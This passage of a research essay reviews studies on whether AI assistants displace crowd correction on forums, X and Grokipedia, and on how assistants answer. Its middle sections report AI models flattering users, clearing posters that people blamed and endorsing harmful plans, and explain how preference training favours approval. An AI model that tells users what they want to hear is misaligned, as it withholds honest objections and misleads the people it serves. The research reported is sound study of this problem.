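Few people had adopted ChatGPT by May 2023, so Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25. Posts in the informational communities rose by 24% relative to the hobby communities. They don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began showing AI summaries above its search results in the same period, and either change could have affected how many people reached the site.

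The counts could also hide a decline if AI had written many of the newer posts. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through software that scores how machine-like a text is. By their estimate, the share of AI-written posts rose only two to three percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. That difference would have to be about five points for the 8.3% decline to be possible again. They found no extra rise among 223,775 comments, where people give the advice and correct it. The comment result is weaker because the software could barely distinguish human comments from those written by two of the four models they tested, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2.

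This does not necessarily undermine the Stack Overflow result. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that pre-existing drift is large enough to produce any of the published estimates, but they measured that drift between types of Reddit community, and the Stack Overflow study used comparison sites over the same weeks. The two findings are also compatible if the sites differ, a possibility Ibrahim and Zaki raise. Stack Overflow is strict about which questions it accepts, so someone with a borderline question has a good reason to ask a chatbot. Programming also suits an assistant because the user can run the code to see whether it works. Someone deciding whether to fight an eviction, by contrast, may want to hear from a person who has done it.

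Steady post counts on Reddit also don't mean that anyone is checking the answers people get from an assistant. Someone may post as often as before and also ask ChatGPT fifty questions they would never have posted. Other Reddit users won't see those fifty answers unless somebody shares them.

### Bringing the assistant's answer to the forum

Some people do show them. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) studied House086, a Chinese forum with more than 166,000 members for people with lymphoma and their families. A keyword search found 337 relevant threads from after ChatGPT's release in which members brought up AI. Such threads increased from fewer than two a month to more than 17 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its popular model in early 2025.

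In one thread, a caregiver asked whether the national insurance scheme had started to cover an expensive lymphoma drug, and later explained that a chatbot had said so. One member couldn't find the news, and another confirmed that patients still paid the full price. In another thread, a chatbot had strongly recommended a treatment that the patient's doctor advised against. Experienced members explained that the treatment came in two forms, and that only one was risky for people with weakened immune systems. The patient went to other doctors, who followed the course the chatbot and the forum had supported.

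He describes this as moving the work of interpretation "downstream", meaning that the assistant answers first and the crowd deals with the consequences. Peer correction can therefore continue after the switch to assistants, at least for people who belong to a forum and think to go back to it.

This correction is patchier than the word "checking" suggests, though. Only 76 of the 337 threads (22.6%) asked members to weigh conflicting sources of advice, and in 69 of those the AI's output was one of the sources. Even in these 76 threads, members said nothing about the AI 71.1% of the time, and instead answered the medical question or comforted the person who asked it. Such replies may well be what a frightened patient needs, and they can correct a false belief without mentioning the AI, but later readers won't learn which part of the AI's answer was wrong.

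Members were sometimes wrong too. One patient panicked after a chatbot flagged a dangerously low value in a laboratory report. A member suggested that the chatbot had misread it, but then looked at the uploaded report and found that the value was abnormal.

He has followed the forum for a long time. He coded the threads with the help of a language model and checked them himself, but no second person coded them independently, so the percentages are approximate. A bigger limitation is that a study of forum threads can only include people who came back to the forum. Nobody knows how many members read a chatbot's answer, believed it and never posted. And when the forum does correct an answer, the correction stays on the forum, so the next patient who asks the chatbot about the drug may get the same false information.

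### Grok and Community Notes on X

On X, an AI assistant and a crowd of volunteers both fact-check posts. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok in a reply to any post and get a public answer, usually within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The volunteers, who write Community Notes, are slower, so Grok might be giving them less reason to write.

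A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimates that Grok's arrival reduced activity on Community Notes. According to Indicator, an online publication that covers Community Notes closely, they used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project what would have happened without it, then compared the projection with the following three months. Requests for notes, the number of contributors, the notes they wrote and the ratings they gave were all below the projection by statistically significant amounts. Indicator does not report how large the differences were.

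The finding is hard to weigh without the sizes. Significance means only that the gap was larger than chance would easily produce, and on a platform as big as X even a small gap can be significant. Ibrahim and Zaki's placebo dates are also a reason to be wary of this kind of method. Three months is a short period from which to estimate a trend, and Indicator's account gives no sign of a comparison group. If interest in Community Notes was fading for some other reason in spring 2025, perhaps because political news had calmed down, the calculation would wrongly attribute the decline to Grok. Renault and colleagues also noticed a substantial drop in proposed notes after Grok's arrival. They suspect that Grok is replacing notes but say their data cannot show it.

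Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), by contrast, see Grok as an early complement to Community Notes rather than a replacement. Their paper, *Asking Grok*, covers 169,137 exchanges with Grok between March and May 2025. They found little overlap between the posts people asked Grok about and those that received notes. Where both appeared, Grok usually came first, and its involvement did not predict whether corrections followed.

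Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found a similarly small overlap a year later. Of 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026, 84.4% had no note written by volunteers, and only 3.3% had a note that X displayed. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged about half of the posts to be true. Users can't get that kind of confirmation from notes, because X doesn't display notes that say a post is accurate.

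Both theories predict a small overlap, so finding one doesn't show which is right. Few posts will have both a Grok reply and a volunteer's note if Grok and the volunteers attend to different posts, or if volunteers move on when they see that Grok has already answered. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies didn't predict later corrections, which counts somewhat against the second theory, though comparing individual posts would miss volunteers who have given up on the program altogether. An experiment could distinguish between the theories by hiding Grok's replies on a random set of posts and checking whether those posts get more notes.

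Grok's answers also reach fewer people than notes do, so if Grok is replacing notes, corrections are reaching a smaller audience. A displayed note appears directly under the post, where everyone who sees the post can read it. Grok's reply appears further down the thread, and Bobek and colleagues found that it seldom reaches many people besides the person who asked.

Meanwhile, AI has been taking over the writing of Community Notes. X began allowing AI note writers in 2025, and Indicator found that eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. People still rate these notes before X displays them, but much of the crowd's work has changed from writing corrections to approving them.

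### An encyclopedia written by a model

Grokipedia goes further and has a model do the writing and editing. xAI launched the online encyclopedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) describes it as essentially a copy of Wikipedia to which Grok adds details and more articles. It started with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *称要超越维基百科，马斯克的AI百科Grokipedia已三个多月无更新* (2026).

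Readers cannot edit a Grokipedia article. They can suggest a correction, which Grok accepts or rejects, as PCWPlus' *Elon Musk AI-Wikipediája hónapok óta halott* explains. On Stack Overflow, human reviewers vote on suggested edits. Two approvals usually apply an edit and two rejections discard it, according to *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026). Most changes to Wikipedia need no approval.

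Grokipedia keeps a record of the suggestions. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) reports collecting 13,116 of them, made by 4,506 people in the site's first month. Each record held the proposed change, Grok's feedback, and details such as who proposed the change and when. So an outsider who knows how to query the site can find out what somebody objected to and how Grok responded, which is more than a private chat offers. But Grokipedia has no equivalent of Wikipedia's requests for comment when a reader and Grok disagree.

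The weakness of relying on a single judge became obvious in 2026, when Grokipedia's judge stopped ruling on suggested corrections. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, examined 225,496 suggestions across 34,519 pages and found none that Grokipedia had marked as accepted or rejected after 24 April, PCWPlus reported in August. Readers could still submit corrections. The only sign that no person or machine was handling them was a message in the site's panel for recent changes, "No live edits available right now".

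CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was again checking some articles and processing suggestions. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) still found plenty to correct, though he credits Grokipedia with being good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

The 225,496 suggestions are encouraging in one respect, because they show that many people will report errors in text that a machine wrote. They average more than six for each page in Lawfare's sample, but the sample left out pages with no suggestions, so the average across the whole site may be far lower. For months, however, Grokipedia had nobody to act on these reports.

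### Which crowds are shrinking?

Stack Overflow's crowd is clearly shrinking, and ChatGPT very probably caused a good part of the early fall. Community Notes has lost human writers, at least as a share of those whose notes appear, but it is much less certain that Grok drove volunteers away. Reddit's informational communities have held steady or grown. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues that found only limited effects on Wikipedia contributions. Members of House086 now help people who have already asked an assistant, although He did not measure whether the forum as a whole is growing. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar role for 80 Reddit communities of artists and other creators, whose members teach one another how to use AI tools.

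So far, crowds seem to lose most when an assistant can answer the question and the user can test the answer alone. They seem to lose less when people want experience or company as well as facts. Similarly, the 217 people in Pang and colleagues' survey said they used AI for convenience and went to communities for questions that were complex or depended on trust. The researchers recruited many of them through those communities, so the survey probably overstates how loyal the general public is to such communities.

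Nobody has measured whether corrections have declined along with the questions. On Stack Overflow, corrections could decline faster than questions. Late comments there mostly come from outsiders, many of whom presumably found the page while looking for help with their own problems. In survey data that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues analysed, programmers who use ChatGPT visit the site less often than similar programmers who don't. Old answers stay online, but with fewer visitors, it is less likely that someone will notice when one has stopped working and say so.

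## What happens to people who hear only the assistant?

A Reddit user asked whether it had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply explained that the lack of bins was deliberate and that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered "No" to the same question and called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. Someone who asked only GPT-4o would not have learned what the park expected of them.

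The Decoder, a technology news site, took this example from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the closest direct comparison of a crowd's verdicts with those of AI models. The paper is about people's conduct rather than code, so users can't run the advice to see whether it works.

### Two thousand posts that Reddit judged

On the Reddit community r/AmITheAsshole, people describe their own disputes and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters give a verdict, usually with reasons, and readers vote on the comments. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster, gave each post to 11 models and asked for only a verdict. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the tests ran from March to August 2025 and the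 models included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all of which now have successors.

The 51% figure shows that the models often disagreed with the crowd, but it doesn't show whether they were flattering the author or judging badly. The researchers chose only posts where the top comment blamed the author, so the crowd's rate of clearing authors was 0%. Tossing a coin would have cleared about half of them.

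Another test can tell these apart. Researchers take a post whose author the crowd cleared and rewrite it with the other person in the dispute as narrator. A model that agrees with the crowd will clear one narrator and blame the other, while a model that sides with whoever is asking will clear both. Random verdicts would clear both narrators in 25% of pairs. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports results from this test for four newer models, using 1,000 pairs of posts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through its API, which is meant for programmers, and in 43.0% through its public chat interface. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. So at least some models lean towards the person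 asking.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed the behaviour in 47% of the replies that took an explicit position. The median model took one on 1,432 statements, so a typical model explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set.

The crowd can misjudge who was in the wrong. The researchers took each verdict from a single top comment in a community with its own norms, although they report similar results with judgements from paid crowdworkers. Reddit's readers, like the models, hear only the poster's side, and some of the posters whom the models cleared may have been in the right. But even when the crowd's verdict is wrong, its comments show the poster how the dispute looks to other people.

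### How approval affects people

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether hearing approval instead of an objection changes what people think and intend to do. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined having written one of four r/AmITheAsshole posts. In all four cases, the top comment had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. The researchers randomly assigned people to read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a critical one. They had GPT-4o write the critical replies by restating a Reddit comment's arguments in its own style, so the experiment comes close to comparing an assistant's answer with a crowd's objection while keeping the style the same.

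The published paper includes an experiment with 801 people that was not in the preprint. The researchers reused the four disputes, but told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the last experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

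The table shows how people who received approval differed from those who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7. Repair means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute (804 people) | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label (801 people) | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
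| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

The labels made no detectable difference to either outcome. People trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but an approving reply swayed them about as much under either label. This suggests that an objection can work even if it comes from software. Experiments with critic models test this more directly.

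No group in these experiments received a neutral reply or no reply at all, so the differences could arise because approval made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them less sure, or both. In the live chat, the chatbot also approved or condemned people without regard to who had been at fault, so someone who had done nothing wrong might have had good reason not to apologise. The researchers asked people straight after the chat what they intended to do, but didn't follow up to see whether they made peace.

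Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and last experiments, they also trusted the approving model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair" when it was only agreeing with them. People who post on Reddit presumably enjoy approval just as much, but other readers can vote a harsher comment to the top even if the poster prefers the kindest one.

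### Why training on approval can remove an objection

Developers often train assistants on people's preferences. They show someone two answers to the same request and record which one the person prefers. They use many such choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

An assistant differs from a Reddit thread mainly in who rates the answers. On r/AmITheAsshole, readers with nothing at stake outnumber the author, and some of them will sympathise with the other person. If the people rating an assistant's answers are the ones who asked the questions, the people they quarrelled with have no vote. "You owe her an apology" might get the most votes on Reddit, but the person who has to apologise might still rate it below "your feelings are valid".

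Even a mild preference for approval can have a large effect. In the usual mathematical model, if a fraction p of raters prefer the approving answer, its score exceeds the critical answer's by ln(p / (1 − p)). Training rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and a number called β sets the strength of that penalty. If training finds the best possible trade-off between the two, it multiplies the odds of the approving answer by

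(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, this comes to 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving the critical one about once in 59 replies. So a 60–40 split among raters can in principle lead to nearly unanimous answers from the model. Real training usually stops short of this limit, and developers also train for other things, including accuracy.

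Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that raters in three public collections of human preferences chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where the user deserved agreement. The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

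However, their results for moral and interpersonal claims fit the concern about who votes. When a user's claim of this kind was invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings by annotators from five countries, it was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. The collections differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who votes.

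An assistant may leave out an objection that it is able to produce. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares models' independent judgements of r/AmITheAsshole disputes with their replies to the user. Judging independently, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the poster at fault in 94% of evaluations. When it replied to the user, it switched from blaming the poster to clearing them at a rate of 27.7%, the lowest in the study.

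Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to account for people absent from the conversation by having a model list those whom the user's behaviour affects, draft several replies, and predict which drafts each person would find unacceptable. Training then favours drafts that nobody is predicted to reject. This reduced the rate at which Qwen3-8B cleared authors whom Reddit had blamed from 75.0% to 34.1%, and the rate at which it cleared both narrators from 62.9% to 26.6%. The same model predicts everyone's reactions, though, so it can't raise an objection that only a real neighbour or sister would think of. General warnings don't tell people what a model left out, and the paper cites research in which labels warning people about a model's sycophancy did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

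### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Most studies of sycophancy use APIs, while most people use an app or a website. Klem and Peters tested both in 2026, scoring replies for four kinds of sycophancy. On average, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases in the consumer version and 63.6% through the API. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash (57.4% against 47.1%) were also more sycophantic in the consumer version. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its chat interface than through the API, mainly because the chat interface was much less likely to clear both narrators. Studies that rely on APIs may therefore underestimate how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter.

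These averages probably make the models look worse than they are. Only one of the four measures is the test with two narrators. The others count replies that validate the user's feelings, soften criticism or accept the user's framing, and a tactful critic might do all of these. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes rewriting human comments to engage more warmly with the author while reaching the same conclusions. The rewritten comments scored as more sycophantic, although they still said the author was wrong.

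Developers report progress in reducing sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. An author who argues with commenters on Reddit may persuade some of them, but their original objections usually stay on the page.

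Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations in which users push back. In a test that continued real conversations where earlier versions had given in, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports scores for two later models on a separate scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better: 1.77 for Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5. These tests and their definitions are Anthropic's own, so the results can't be compared with those from Reddit.

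Assistants that remember their users may agree with them too readily. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points when a profile of the user was inserted just before a question. Strangers on a forum usually know much less about the person they are answering.

### Wrong facts with nothing to contradict them

Factual questions have correct answers, so researchers can measure more directly what happens when an assistant gets one wrong. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. When 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, they overlooked ChatGPT's misinformation 39% of the time and preferred its answers 35% of the time. When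 they preferred a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they explained that it was thorough and well written.

The 52% figure is out of date because current models are far better at programming. The finding that good writing can hide an error may still hold, though it rests on only 12 people. The study also favours Stack Overflow in one respect, because it compared ChatGPT with answers that askers had accepted, which leaves out questions that nobody answered.

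*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, more recent experiment in which 917 people answered questions about subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. The answers were in YouTube videos under five minutes long. Some participants had only the videos, and others could also ask an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, and then the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers in the third.

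In that third round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video answered about 20% of the questions correctly. They scored 29 points lower on short videos and 32 points lower on long ones than people who had also skipped that part but had no assistant. People who had watched it scored only 5 to 9 points below those with no assistant. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in every group, so people who had accepted a false answer felt about as sure as everyone else.

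When the assistant was misleading, people asked it and then watched the relevant part of the video for only 15.7% of questions on short videos and 13.8% on long ones, although checking would have taken a few minutes at most. These shares were higher than with the helpful assistant (7.9% and 9.9%), so a few people probably became suspicious.

Participants chose whether to watch, and careful people may be more likely to watch and better at answering, so watching may protect people less than these figures suggest. The misleading assistant was also wrong more than 90% of the time, right after two rounds in which it had earned people's trust, so the experiment shows what effect a wrong answer can have, but not how often people get one. Nobody saw an objection beside the answer, so the experiment didn't measure how much a visible rebuttal would have helped.

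The same study shows why people rely on assistants. Among participants who skipped the relevant part of the video, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points. Since the gains and losses were roughly equal in size, someone who never checks should still benefit on average if the assistant is right more than about half the time. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is reasonable for a quiz about the Louvre but not for a question about medication.

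### When the assistant is better than the thread

People who ask an assistant instead of a crowd lose corrections only if the crowd would have provided them. On Stack Overflow, most obsolete answers stayed unchanged even after someone pointed out the problem. Kabir and colleagues cite earlier research finding that novices there often met arrogant or rude comments, which discouraged them from posting. And people whose questions go unanswered get no corrections either. For people in these situations, an assistant that is usually right may be a clear improvement.

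In Sierra Leone, the alternative to an assistant is often a slow and expensive web connection. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied 469 teachers there who could message a chatbot through WhatsApp. They sent 40,350 queries over 17 months, mostly about facts and concepts. Loading an average web page used about 3,100 times as much data as receiving a chatbot answer, and people there typically pay for mobile data by the megabyte or gigabyte.

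To compare quality, the researchers recruited 25 other teachers from around the world. They showed each teacher ten queries, each paired with either the chatbot's answer or the text of a web page from Google's top five results, without saying which it was. The teachers reported inaccuracies in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the web pages. They also rated the chatbot's answers more than a point higher on five-point scales for relevance and helpfulness. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a current model would probably do better.

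This comparison puts the web at a disadvantage. The researchers picked one of the top five results at random, while a person searching can look at several and choose. Some raters marked a page as inaccurate because it did not fully answer the question, and one query about "effect" had led to a page about "affect". The study also left out reddit.com and the homework site brainly.com because the researchers' software couldn't access their content. The study is therefore evidence that a chatbot can beat a typical web page, but not that it can beat a thread where people correct one another.

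The ratings also may not reflect all of the chatbot's errors. The researchers confirmed at least three false claims in the 100 answers, including one that English has no two-letter words.

An assistant can also raise objections that a person would not hear from friends. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief weakened, and the change lasted. A chatbot can respond to the particular evidence that someone finds convincing for as long as they want to talk, which few commenters have the patience to do. But the researchers had instructed this chatbot to change people's minds. Without that instruction, an ordinary assistant may agree with the user instead. The study did not compare the chatbot with a forum, so it doesn't show which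 persuades people better.

The strongest evidence against the gloomy view comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which included the comparison with no AI that Cheng and colleagues lacked. The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest in a fund or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided either straight away, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

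Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported what the user was already inclined to do. Yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. If flattery had pushed them further in the direction they already leaned, they should have ended up further apart. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82.3% had expected people to move apart.

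The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than having no chat. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants preferred approval, but the alternative in that study was a chatbot that condemned them. People may like some flattery but dislike too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time.

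A mostly agreeable chatbot could still change people's minds in this experiment, perhaps because most people have less pride at stake when dividing three dollars with a stranger than when deciding who ruined a wedding. The results are a good reason to ask an assistant rather than nobody. But no group in the experiment saw comments from other people, so a few strangers' objections might have improved the decisions more.

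## Does it help to show several answers from the same model?

When people asked ChatGPT in 2023 which country had the highest life expectancy, it sometimes answered Japan and sometimes Hong Kong. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gives Hong Kong as the correct answer for that year. Someone who asked only once could easily have got the wrong answer and had no reason to doubt it, but seeing both answers would at least have shown them that there was something to check.

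Repeated sampling is the simplest of the three substitutes for a crowd, because it needs no other people and no second model. First, the software puts the same question to the model several times, in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the next. Then it groups the answers by meaning. For example, "From Spain" and "Spanish" count as the same answer to a question about a footballer's nationality. A common test is whether each answer implies the other, which a small language model can check. Finally, the interface shows the reader where the groups differ, and perhaps how many samples fall into each.

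### Which errors do repeated samples expose?

Suppose the answers to a question fall into k groups, and the model gives them with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ. The runs are independent, so the chance that all n samples give the first answer is p₁ⁿ, and likewise for the others. The chance that the samples do not all agree is therefore

1 − (p₁ⁿ + p₂ⁿ + … + pₖⁿ).

If a model has three possible answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, three samples will all agree with probability 0.216 + 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.244. About 76% of readers will therefore see a disagreement, which gives them some warning when the most common answer is wrong.

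Now suppose the model has learned a misconception and repeats it with probability 0.95. All three samples will repeat it 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). A reader would need 14 samples for a better than even chance of seeing any other answer. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the second model has only one alternative answer.

| Number of samples | Disagreement when the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | Disagreement when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 |
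|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 10% |
| 3 | 76% | 14% |
| 5 | 92% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 40% |

Repeated samples therefore expose errors that vary from one sample to the next, but not errors the model makes consistently. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true, so a model that gives a correct answer 95% of the time produces the same pattern of agreement as one that repeats a misconception 95% of the time.

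Agreement among a few samples is also weak evidence that an answer is stable. If a model gives an answer only 37% of the time, three samples will still all contain that answer about one time in 20.

When the samples do disagree, the majority may be wrong. If the correct answer in the first example is the one with probability 0.3, it appears at least once among three samples 66% of the time but wins a majority only 22% of the time. A reader who picks the majority answer will usually be wrong, even though the correct answer is often on the screen.

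### How do readers respond to conflicting answers?

Lee and colleagues tested this on 252 people. Each person read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The researchers took one correct passage (the United Kingdom) and one incorrect passage (Germany) from ChatGPT, edited them to have the same structure, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. Some people read passages that agreed, and others read passages that named different countries. Everyone then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity from 1 to 7.

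The table shows the estimated effect of a conflict between passages, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. The estimates adjust for other differences, such as the share of passages that were correct.

| Group analysed | Perceived capacity of the AI | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.16 (−0.23 to −0.09) | +0.13 (0.07 to 0.20) |
| Two passages, compared with one | −0.18 (−0.26 to −0.10) | +0.11 (0.03 to 0.18) |
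| Three passages, compared with one | −0.13 (−0.23 to −0.03) | No significant effect |

All of these effects are small. Two passages worked better than three, perhaps because three took more effort to compare. Many people shown three passages also followed the majority and ignored the passage that disagreed, even when it was the correct one.

The comprehension result is less secure than the one for perceived capacity. Before the adjustments, people with conflicting passages scored about the same as people with matching ones. Exactly one of two conflicting passages was always correct, while two matching passages were either both correct or both wrong. This makes it hard for any adjustment to separate the benefit of seeing a conflict from the benefit of having one correct passage instead of none.

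Among people who had guessed a different country before reading, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer when the passages agreed, but only 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer when one of three passages disagreed with the other two.

People resisted correct majorities about as much as wrong ones, so the apparent reduction in overreliance may not be a real one. When the majority was wrong, 11 of 16 people switched to its answer, compared with 18 of 19 when all the passages were wrong. When the majority was right, 27 of 38 switched, compared with 36 of 38 when all the passages were right. The groups are small, but the results suggest that conflicting answers made people more attached to their first guess rather than better at telling which answer was right.

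The study also used just one question, which few participants could answer beforehand, and did not let participants look anything up. Conflicting answers about tax or medicine might prompt people to check a source, or might confuse them more. Lee and colleagues suggest showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less reliable. But a model that is right 95% of the time overall may still be unreliable on a particular subject. Software could instead generate a second answer in the background every time and show it only when it conflicts with the first.

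Readers can also notice a conflict within a single answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a fictional assistant, Theta. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. In one, Brazil was described as having more than two thirds of South America's population, but the figures given were around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent.

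Contradictions in the explanation seemed to help people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation did not contradict itself. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and there were only three, so the questions that had them may simply have been easier. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject correct answers.

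*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people relied less on inconsistent answers than on consistent ones, and that the difference was larger among those who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines. A short explanation of why answers vary may therefore help people use the variation.

Links to sources worked better in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and increased agreement with correct ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. A source can supply information that the model lacks, which another answer from the same model can't do. However, 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link.

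### Does seeing many answers reduce trust?

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, found no significant difference in people's ratings of trust, workload or the model's human-likeness when they saw ten answers from GPT-4 instead of one. The 19 participants, nearly all students, saw one answer and then ten answers to the same question, or the reverse. A third condition, in which the interface coloured similar sentences to make ten answers easier to compare, also made no significant difference to the ratings.

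The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The interviews also suggest that people drew opposite conclusions from the answers they saw, which would make an average effect harder to detect. Some saw GPT-4 repeatedly give the answer that Jupiter is denser than Saturn. One said the repetition suggested that the model was drawing on a reliable source, and another said they wouldn't even check Google. The answer was correct, but they would have had the same reasons to trust a wrong answer that GPT-4 repeated as consistently.

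Another question was a logic puzzle about three people from different families. Keira is the eldest child and has a brother. Clarissa is the youngest and has a brother. Olive is also the youngest and has a sister. Which of the three has an older brother? The answer is Clarissa, but in one set of ten answers that the researchers reproduce, eight began by naming Keira. Two of those eight then argued for Clarissa, contradicting their own first sentence. Someone who went with the majority would have got the puzzle wrong. Seeing the disagreement was still useful, because it led one participant to conclude that the model had "no idea what it's talking about".

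Trust ratings are an imperfect guide to behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment in which an interface linking an assistant's claims to evidence significantly reduced people's trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

### Showing where long answers differ

Readers can manage to compare ten short answers to a puzzle, but not ten biographies. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that does most of the comparison for them. It displays one answer and checks it against other samples, 20 in the paper's example.

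The software splits the displayed answer into short claims, such as "Rodrigo is Spanish", and turns each claim into a question ("What is Rodrigo's nationality?"). It then looks for an answer in every other sample and groups the answers by meaning. A small bar above the relevant word shows how many samples support it (blue) or contradict it (orange). The bar stays empty for samples that don't mention the subject. Clicking the word shows the alternatives and the sentences they come from.

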